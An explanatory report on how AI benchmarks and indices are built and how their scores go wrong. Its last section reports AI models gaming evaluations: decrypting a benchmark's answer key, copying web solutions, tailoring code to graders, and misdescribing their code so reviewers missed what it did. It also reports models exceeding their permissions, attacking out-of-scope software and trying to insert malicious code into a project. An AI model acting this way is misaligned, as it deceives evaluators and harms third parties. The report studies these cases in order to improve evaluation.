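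AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a scale from 0 to 1 for its index by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A model rated 1,800 gets 0.65. A lead of 100 Elo points, enough to win about 64% of comparisons, adds only 0.75 points to the index. The conversion formula is a choice, and a different one would change the totals. The company also freezes each model's converted rating when the model joins the index, while the public Elo ratings keep changing.

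The weights matter most for models with uneven abilities. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category, with an overall score of 26.0. If knowledge work had 70% of the weight and the other categories had 10% each, the model would score 34.8. If coding had the 70% instead, it would score 21.8.

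Changing how an index weights its tests can also reverse a ranking, even when both weightings are defensible. In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Trier 4 by 97.6% to 87.8%, but trails it on Humanity's Last Exam with tools by 57.2% to 65.0%. If an index weighted these two tests equally, Astra would lead by 77.4 to 76.4. If Humanity's Last Exam counted for 60%, Fable 5.1 would lead by 74.1 to 73.4.

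A test's influence on an index also depends on how widely the models' scores vary. All six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, so at a 10% weight the test could separate them by at most about a third of a point on an index. Scores on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard range from about 11% to 65%, so at the same weight that test could separate models by more than five points. Replacing a saturated test with a hard one therefore gives that category more influence on the ranking, even if its official weight stays the same.

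The choice of tests in an index also affects the gap between two models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, while Astra led by two points on the company's Coding Agent Index. Astra scored six points higher than Sol on Humanity's Last Exam and about 80 Elo points higher on AA-Briefcase, but about 80 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA. GDPval-AA isn't among the nine tests in version 5 of the Intelligence Index, so that lower score would no longer count against Astra.

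OpenAI introduced Astra as the world's most intelligent model. In its launch table, Astra ranked first among the models listed on Terminal-Bench 4.0, BrowseComp and AutomationBench, but fourth of six on the Intelligence Index, with 61.2, behind three Anthropic models. A developer can support such a claim with individual benchmarks even when an index with different components ranks the model lower.

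As with single benchmarks, scores from different versions of a composite index can't be compared directly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 60 for Claude Fable 5 on version 4.1 in June. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 with new grader models, which raised scores slightly, and OpenAI's table lists Fable 5 at 62.1. Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 66 on version 4.1.1, while its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 65 on version 5.0.1. The lower score doesn't mean the newer model is worse, because version 5.0.1 includes harder tests. Fable 5.2 leads that version of the index, on which comparable models have a median score of 40.

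### The Epoch Capabilities Index

For its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI estimates each model's general ability from its results on many benchmarks. It does not weight the benchmarks by hand, and it publishes a confidence interval with each estimate. By this measure, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since.

The method comes from item-response theory, which testing agencies use to compare students who sat different exams. The statistical model gives each AI model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and predicts a score of:

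1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with a model's ability. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match all the published scores.

This allows comparisons between models tested on different sets of benchmarks. If one model has results on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another has results on 2 and 3, benchmark 2 links them. The curve also handles saturation better than an average. With a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, raising a model's ability from 0 to 1 lifts its expected score from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 5 lifts the score by only 1.1 points, from 98.2% to 99.3%. A small gain near the top can therefore reflect a large gain in ability, but chance or a few faulty questions could easily produce the same gain.

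The index still depends on which benchmarks go into it. If most of them test mathematics and code, it mostly measures ability in those two areas. Scoring models with a single number also means assuming that they differ mainly in one general ability, so a model that is excellent at proofs and poor at office work gets a middling score.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out another drawback of the ECI. It can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to anything outside them, but for the same reason its units have no everyday meaning. A five-point lead, for example, can't be converted into hours of work or money saved.

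### METR's time horizon

METR's measure does have an everyday unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
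2. The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and can change their scores.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same S shape as the one in the ECI, but with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. If t is the human time in minutes and p the chance of success, it is:

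ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Suppose a model has α = 3 and β = 0.5. Its chance of success is 73% on a 16-minute task, 50% on a 64-minute task and 27% on a task of just over four hours. Its 50% horizon is therefore 64 minutes, but its 80% horizon, which METR also publishes, is only about nine minutes. The shorter figure is more relevant to an employer who needs reliable work without supervision.

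The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work on its own. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

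METR warns against treating an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a working day of someone's job. Its testers knew nothing about the tasks beforehand, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of an employee who knows the project. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear goals and automatic grading. Horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates but differ greatly in length.

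### How precise are time horizons?

Estimates of a model's time horizon are very uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Because the top of that range is almost four times the bottom, a 20% difference between two models' horizons is, for practical purposes, a tie.

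The growth rate of METR's time horizons is much more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of the task lengths, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors shift the whole trend line up or down without making it steeper. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's harder tasks had more skilled human testers, which would make the times for those tasks too short and could make the doubling time wrong.

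An earlier change of tasks supports the same conclusion. METR (2026) expanded its task suite in January and re-estimated its figures for models from 2023 onwards. Combined with the old figures for earlier models, the new estimates gave a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, the same as before.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal multiples of human time mean equal progress. They reanalysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also report that 29% of the task lengths are experts' figures, because METR had no valid timings for those tasks. They still accept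 the overall exponential trend.

### The November 2026 results

By May 2026, METR's tasks were too easy for the best models. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because its suite had too few very long tasks to show where a strong model starts to fail half the time. Longer tasks take a lot of work to add, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work.

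*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results on a new set of harder tasks. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Growing from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, or 17 months at that pace, so the two findings are consistent. At the same pace, the fourfold uncertainty in Opus 4.5's horizon is two doublings, or about seven months of progress.

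Extending the trend by converting scores from another index is riskier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) discusses an estimate that converts ECI scores into METR horizons and gives September's leading models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. METR's similar figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, and an 80% horizon is always shorter. Naam calculates that the converted figure is 133 times the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal work, which would make OpenAI's about 12 minutes. Differences in the tasks could explain much of this gap, and the conversion adds its own error, so his comparison is better evidence against the conversion than against METR's measurements.

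Models did worse when METR tested them on work that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had urged similar caution after studying whether AI progress was speeding up. It found an acceleration on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. We therefore can't assume that a 3.6-month doubling time on checkable tasks also applies to choosing a research direction or judging an argument.

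## How often does a benchmark grade the work wrongly?

More tasks and more trials make a score more precise, but they don't correct grading errors. A hidden test that requires a function name missing from the instructions will reject the same good solution on every run. Audits in 2026 found faults in about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, 31% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 42% of the problems in FrontierMath.

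### False passes and false failures

A false failure occurs when the grader rejects correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue was a request for one of pylint's tools to show type hints in diagrams. The developer who fixed it added a function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. A correct solution without a function of that name therefore fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

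A false pass occurs when the grader accepts work that doesn't meet the requirements. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one from DeepSWE. The agent had to let users of a small programming language assign values to part of a list in reverse order. The tests only assigned values from a separate list, which worked. But assigning the list [10, 20, 30] to its own reverse should produce [30, 20, 10], and the agent's code produces [10, 20, 10] because it overwrites the 30 with 10 before copying it.

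The two kinds of error push a score in opposite directions. If s is the measured score, f the share of passes that are false and g the share of failures that are false, the true success rate is:

s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × g

Suppose an agent scores 60%, with 10% of its passes and 25% of its failures graded wrongly. Its true success rate is 64%, made up of the 54% of trials it correctly passed and the 10% it was wrongly failed on. The score is only four points too low, although 16% of the trials were graded wrongly, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. The errors can still distort rankings, because strict tests favour a model that writes code the way the original developer did, and weak tests favour one that skips unusual cases.

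### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models caused the remaining failures. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked every fault the engineers reported.

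At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

- About 49 had tests that require details of one particular solution, as in the pylint example.
- About 26 had tests for features that the description doesn't mention. In one, a developer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The task describes one of the bugs, but the tests check all three.
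- About seven had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, and faulty tasks are bound to be overrepresented among those. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that such a sample shows how tests go wrong but not how common the faults are in the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. The audit was also poorly suited to finding false passes, since it began with failures.

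Claude Opus 5 later reached 97.0% in Vals AI's test, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. If no agent could pass the faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would be within about 14 tasks of that limit, with little room to show further progress. Before Claude Opus 5's result, OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and took this as a sign that the model had seen the fixes in training.

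OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed" on its benchmark page.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in Pro. An automatic filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the 286 tasks in two ways.

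In one review, agents based on Codex examined each task several times by running the tests, reading the surrounding code and studying how models had failed. A researcher then made the final decision. This review led to 200 tasks being judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automatic analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The engineers agreed with the agents on 74% of the tasks that the agents had flagged.

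| Fault | What is wrong | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They require details that the instructions don't give | Lowers them |
| Underspecified instructions | They omit a requirement that the tests check and an agent couldn't reasonably infer | Lowers them |
| Misleading instructions | They point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little, so incomplete work can pass | Raises them |

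The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project that an agent fails if it follows the instructions, because they specify one space and the hidden test requires two.

OpenAI blames the practice of taking tests from pull requests, where developers write them to check one specific change.

### How did models reach 80.3% on a benchmark with so many broken tasks?

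The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed about 105 broken tasks even if it solved every sound one. By the agents' lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't look up which broken tasks a model passed, so any explanation is partly inference.

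Some of the broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check too little. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers chose this fault, low coverage, more often than any other. A model that passed all of these and every sound task would score 75.4%, so weak tests can account for much, but not all, of the gap. This estimate counts only one fault per task, although the engineers often found several.

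Strict tests still accept some correct solutions. An agent may choose the same function name as the developer because both follow the project's conventions. Apart from the 69 tasks with weak tests, there are 180 broken tasks. A model that solved every sound task would need to pass only 20% of these 180 to reach 80.3%, and a model that solved 90% of the sound tasks would need to pass 47%. Neither rate is implausible, so a score of 80.3% doesn't prove that models had memorised anything.

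Memorised fixes probably contributed, though. When OpenAI recommended Pro in February, it had found some cases of contamination, fewer and milder than on Verified. By April, according to Ganhotra, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5 had a note about evidence of memorisation on Pro, and Anthropic's table for Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote.

Later scores are harder to explain without memorisation. Claude Fable 5.2's 93.0% is about 680 of the 731 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task and every task with weak tests, it must also have passed about 72% of the other 180. Either it had memorised many of the fixes, or the engineers judged many tasks faulty even though a strong model can work out the missing details. Verdicts on individual tasks would help show which, because a model can work out a sensible function name but is unlikely to guess that a test requires two spaces when the instructions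 ask for one.

### Error rates published by rival benchmark makers

OpenAI counted broken tasks. Datacurve and Cognition counted wrongly graded trials, and each compared Pro with a benchmark of its own.

In an audit published in May 2026, Datacurve reports that Pro's graders produced 8% false positives (wrong patches that passed) and 25% false negatives (correct patches that failed). According to VentureBeat, which gives slightly different figures, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem.

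| Share of reviewed trials | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong work accepted | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Correct work rejected | 24% | 1.1% |

By these figures, the models' actual solve rate on the Pro sample was about 15 points higher than their graded score. The sample has 900 trials per benchmark but only 30 tasks, so a few unusually bad tasks could change the rates a lot. The judge's own errors would also count as grading errors.

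Cognition's claim is harder to interpret because its FrontierCode announcement states it in two ways. The summary at the top gives a false positive rate 81% lower than Pro's. Further down, the claim is 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", which would also cover false negatives and more than one other benchmark. If Pro's false positive rate were the 8.5% that Datacurve measured, the first version would put FrontierCode's at 1.6%. FrontierCode's tasks are private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

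Datacurve also has a commercial interest in its results, but it published its tasks and the agents' trials, and other researchers have used them to check its graders.

### A much higher estimate of false passes

Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 passing trials from five coding benchmarks. For each trial, an agent listed the requirements in the task's instructions and looked for any that the patch might violate. It then wrote a new test, which had to pass on the reference solution and fail on the patch. A second agent reread the instructions and discarded any test that went beyond them. If a valid test remained, the pass counted as false.

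| Benchmark | Passing trials checked | False passes | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |

The 43.5% is a share of passing trials, while Datacurve's 0.3% is a share of all trials. False passes on DeepSWE are about 20% of all trials, still more than 60 times Datacurve's figure.

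The two methods probably set different standards. Datacurve's judge decided whether a patch solved the problem, while Yao and colleagues' agent searched for any requirement the patch missed and ran code to prove it. DeepSWE's solutions average 668 added lines, compared with 120 for Pro, so there is more to get wrong. A patch can do the main job and still fail because of one mistake, such as assigning a list to its own reverse.

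Yao and colleagues' figure may be too high, since it depends on how strictly an agent reads the instructions. To save work, a reduced version of their method reuses the new tests on other patches for the same task. It rejected 1,822 of the DeepSWE passes, but the full audit had accepted about half of these. They mainly attribute the disagreement to vague instructions. They also checked only passing trials, so their corrections can only lower a score. Correcting false failures too would raise it again.

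Estimates for SWE-bench Verified vary too. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the benchmark's tasks. The new tests targeted code that the old tests never ran, and they had to catch plausible but wrong patches written for the purpose. They rejected 19.78% of the patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the old tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

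Stronger tests can introduce the opposite error, rejecting correct solutions. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 with new tests tied to the reference solution's particular behaviour. They revised or removed those tests.

### Errors in answer keys

Questions with short answers avoid the problems of software tests, but the answer key can be wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reported a higher total, with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

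Expert mathematicians had vetted these problems, but a typical one takes a researcher several hours, so the answer key is hard to check. Scores from before June 2026 probably understated what models could do, although Epoch AI's count doesn't separate wrong answers from other errors.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, found that published research contradicts the answers to about 29% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology questions. The benchmark's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Scale AI later checked a set of health-related questions and estimated an error rate of 18%. Neither figure can be applied to the mathematics questions, because reviewing them requires different work.

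Easy questions also have errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined nine widely used benchmarks and found ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and grading faults. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, many keys treat percentage changes as fixed amounts. If a $20,000 car loses 10% of its value each year, it is worth $16,200 after two years, but a key with this error would give $16,000. GSM8K's automatic grader also takes the last number in a response as the answer, so it would grade "48 eggs, or 4 boxes of 12" as an answer of 12.

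### Errors by model judges

How often a model judge errs depends on what it has to decide. On GDPval, the judge chooses between two pieces of work. Experts often disagree about these choices, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them only slightly less often than they agreed with one another.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) tested a model on the more specific question of whether a solution to a science problem had used a shortcut instead of proper reasoning. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions without seeing the model's verdicts. The model was much better at noticing a shortcut than at identifying its type. In the 67 solutions where the model and the expert both found a shortcut, they agreed on its type only 47.8% of the time, and the model put 45 of the 67 in a catch-all category.

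The researchers also measured how often experts confirmed the model's findings and how often experts found shortcuts the model had missed. They used both rates to correct the overall counts. Benchmark makers could correct a model judge's pass rate the same way by having experts regrade a random sample of its passes and failures.

### Finding faults before release

Review by several experts helps but doesn't catch everything. SWE-bench Verified came out of such a review in 2024, in which three engineers examined each of 1,699 tasks, and the 82 faulty ones still got through. The 2026 audit had a better starting point because its reviewers knew which tasks o3 had repeatedly failed.

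Benchmark makers can also try to break the grader, as FrontierCode's task authors do. Lu and colleagues also ask Cognition's agent Devin to find new ways to cheat, and Cognition's researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 coding tasks with similar checks. The reference solution must score 100%, and both the untouched code and a change that does nothing must score zero. Nearly half the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader must classify correctly.

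*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) tested every gradeable task in a business benchmark with an agent that only repeated each instruction, and this exposed real faults in the grading.

Reviewers can make mistakes too, so some audits require proof that a fault exists. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applied this rule to 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents. When a model flagged a test as possibly too strict, an agent had to write a patch that followed the instructions but differed from the reference solution in the detail at issue. The researchers counted the test as faulty only if it rejected that patch. They then tried to repair tasks, usually by adding the missing requirement to the instructions without giving away the solution. They succeeded in 184 of 588 attempts and removed the tasks they could not repair.

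### Repairing a benchmark after release

Some faults appear only after release. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of version 2.0's 89 tasks in version 2.1. Nine depended on outside software or websites that had changed since the benchmark was built. Eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid solution. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. For example, one task asked for a database query in PostgreSQL's dialect, but its tests required Spark's. User reports led to many of the fixes, and work by the Chinese developer Z.AI contributed to 11 of them.

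Before the repairs, some tasks had defeated every agent. Afterwards, none did. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists scores on both versions for 14 combinations of model and harness, including these:

| Model and harness | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 76.0% | 77.3% | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | 73.3% | 79.1% | +5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 63.8% | +0.9 |
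| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 58.0% | 70.1% | +12.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Terminus 2 | 37.8% | 36.9% | −0.9 |

*Benchmarks as Software* compared 19 agents on the two versions and found that the ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). This is reassuring for anyone who used version 2.0 to tell strong agents from weak ones. But some agents with similar scores switched places. GPT-5.3-Codex overtook GPT-5.4, and Claude Code went from the worse of the two harnesses for Opus 4.6 to clearly the better one.

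FrontierMath had also needed smaller repairs. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two of its hardest problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers and gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch AI reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10%.

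Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail. It would list what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated details the tests require, and how the makers limited leaks. It would also give a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Terminal-Bench already publishes part of this, with a record of the changes to each task.

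## Can an agent score without doing the task?

An agent can pass a task without having the ability the task is meant to measure. It may have learned the answer in training, found it during the test, or exploited a loophole in the grader. The people who submitted the agent may also have given it help that the rules forbid. Searches, exploits and outside help usually leave evidence in the record of the run. Memorised answers are harder to detect, because the agent can present them as if it had just worked them out.

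### Answers learned in training

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public repositories that many AI developers also train their models on. In February 2026, OpenAI tested whether its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorised the official fixes.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5, did the questioning. For each task, it received the description, the developer's fix and the hidden tests, and had 15 turns to find out what the other model had memorized. It could reword its questions, change the general instructions and write the first words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new, task-specific information the other model had revealed. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks.

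For some tasks, each model reproduced the fix or exact details of the task description. OpenAI published an example for each model:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID. It wrote out the correct fix, a small change to the rule for valid usernames in Django, a framework for building websites.
- GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of a sentence from the description. It wrote the two lines that Django's developers had added to the login code.
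- Claude Opus 4.5 received an ID and a summary of what the fix did to Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the right file and function and quoted a comment in the code word for word.

The Gemini example is the most convincing, because the prompt contained nothing about the fix. GPT-5.2 put its two lines a little too early in the function, where they would also reject some users who log in with an email address. The Claude example is weaker evidence, because the fix was to delete the lines Claude quoted. Those lines were therefore in the old code, which every agent can read during the task. Claude had clearly memorised part of Astropy, but that doesn't show it had memorised the fix.

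OpenAI didn't publish the number of affected tasks, so nobody can calculate from this test how much memory raised scores. OpenAI also found a case where memory helped during an ordinary run. The hidden tests for one Django task need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered it too, but an agent without that information would probably have failed.

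When OpenAI used the same method on SWE-bench Pro, no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word, though this result applies only to the models of early 2026.

### Answers found during the test

When Claude Opus 4.6 took BrowseComp as a team of agents, it reached 11 answers through unintended routes, as Anthropic reported in March 2026.

On two questions, Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately looked for the answer key. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that in one of these runs, the model first made hundreds of failed searches across dozens of sites and in twelve languages. It then inferred that such an oddly specific question might come from a test, identified the test and decrypted the answers. In one of the two runs it confirmed its answer with an ordinary web search, and in the other it submitted the answer directly.

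The model tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed. In four cases, it searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply, so the approach can also lower its score.

Anthropic doesn't classify this as misbehaviour, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. That seems fair, since the model was asked a question and looked for the answer. But a correct answer copied from the key is no evidence that the agent can do difficult research. The case also shows that encrypting a benchmark's answers can keep them out of training data but may not stop an agent that sets out to read them.

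The effect on the score was small and depended on how Anthropic corrected it. Blocking the leaks and rerunning the 11 questions lowered the team's score by 0.24 points. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by 0.87 points. Anthropic also found three such answers from a single agent that an earlier check had missed. It marked them as wrong without a rerun, which lowered the single agent's score from 83.97% to 83.73%. On Humanity's Last Exam, correcting three missed cases lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

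### Loopholes and forbidden help

Agents and the people who submit them have also copied answers on Terminal-Bench. After finding several cases, the benchmark's maintainers published new rules for the version 2.0 leaderboard that treat copying by an agent differently from copying by a submitter.

The benchmark's maintainers define reward hacking as a model using a loophole to pass a task without showing the ability the task measures. Most often, the model finds a solution on the internet. The trial then scores zero, but the rest of the submission stands. They define cheating as the submitter changing the benchmark to the agent's advantage or giving the agent information about particular tasks. If this happens, they immediately remove the whole submission and decide case by case whether the organisation may try again.

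| Agent | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OB-1, from OpenBlock | The submitters changed the time limits on version 1.0 | They said they hadn't known this was cheating, and resubmitted |
| OB-1, from OpenBlock | The agent's program contained encrypted solutions | The maintainers removed it, and the company apologised publicly |
| Pilot, from QuantFlow | The submitters uploaded each task's tests along with the agent | The maintainers removed it and invited the company to resubmit |
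| ForgeCode | The agent downloaded solutions and copied them into its own instructions | The maintainers changed the scores of those trials to zero |

Intent doesn't affect whether something counts as cheating. QuantFlow said it had uploaded the tests by accident, but an agent that can read the tests has an advantage either way. ForgeCode is harder to classify. Its agent begins each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several trials it filled this file with a solution from the web. The maintainers treated that as reward hacking, presumably because the agent had fetched the solutions itself.

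Other loopholes are in the grader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 the Terminal-Bench 4.0 task of speeding up a NetworkX function, but raised the target so that the model couldn't meet it easily. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader timed, and tailored its code to the test's examples. Programmers also tune software for the data they expect, so reward hacking isn't always easy to distinguish from good engineering.

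Models may be more likely to take shortcuts when they can't solve a task properly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this on the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, where an agent proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a secret string. OpenAI hid a second copy of the string in the software around the test, which the agent had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that software in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it solved only 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI chose these tasks to provoke cheating, so the rates don't apply to ordinary benchmarks.

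### Defences and their costs

Private tasks protect against memorised and leaked answers but not against a weak grader, and outsiders can't check them for faults. OpenAI now favours them but concedes that writing and grading them takes a lot of resources. Testers usually have to send the tasks to the developer's servers to run the model, so the tasks stay private only if the developer doesn't keep them for training.

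Grading in a separate container, as Terminal-Bench does, makes it harder to tamper with the tests, but the task's author must decide in advance which files will show whether the task was done. That is simple for a program or a musical score, but for a database or a whole computer system, the author needs a way to save its state and restore it for grading. Separate grading also wouldn't have stopped ForgeCode's agent, which retrieved a correct solution from the web.

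Reviewing the full record of a trial can catch copied solutions. Terminal-Bench now requires a complete record of every passing trial on version 2.0, and a model judge searches these records for reward hacking. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings, and the maintainers plan to publish the judge so that developers can check their own runs before submitting them.

Reviewers can miss things, as Anthropic's corrections show, and they can be misled by what an agent writes about its own work. When peralice first read Fable 5.2's flagged runs on a set of tests for cheating, the graders seemed to have made mistakes. On a closer look, peralice found that the model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from its code, which hid what the code did. Reviewers therefore have to compare an agent's account with its files.

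The easiest defence is to tell agents not to look for solutions, as Terminal-Bench does. This lets its maintainers leave internet access on and test agents with all their usual tools.

In a test that OpenAI describes in the system card, the UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated security challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only two of 500. The rule reduced the rate from 12% to 0.4%, but it still depends on the agent obeying it. It may also make the agent avoid pages it could legitimately read, and it gives the agent a strong hint that the task is a test.

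### New tasks against old ones

Testers can also compare a model's scores on old and new tasks. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Older flaws are public, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from flaws dated June to August 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 set |
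|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

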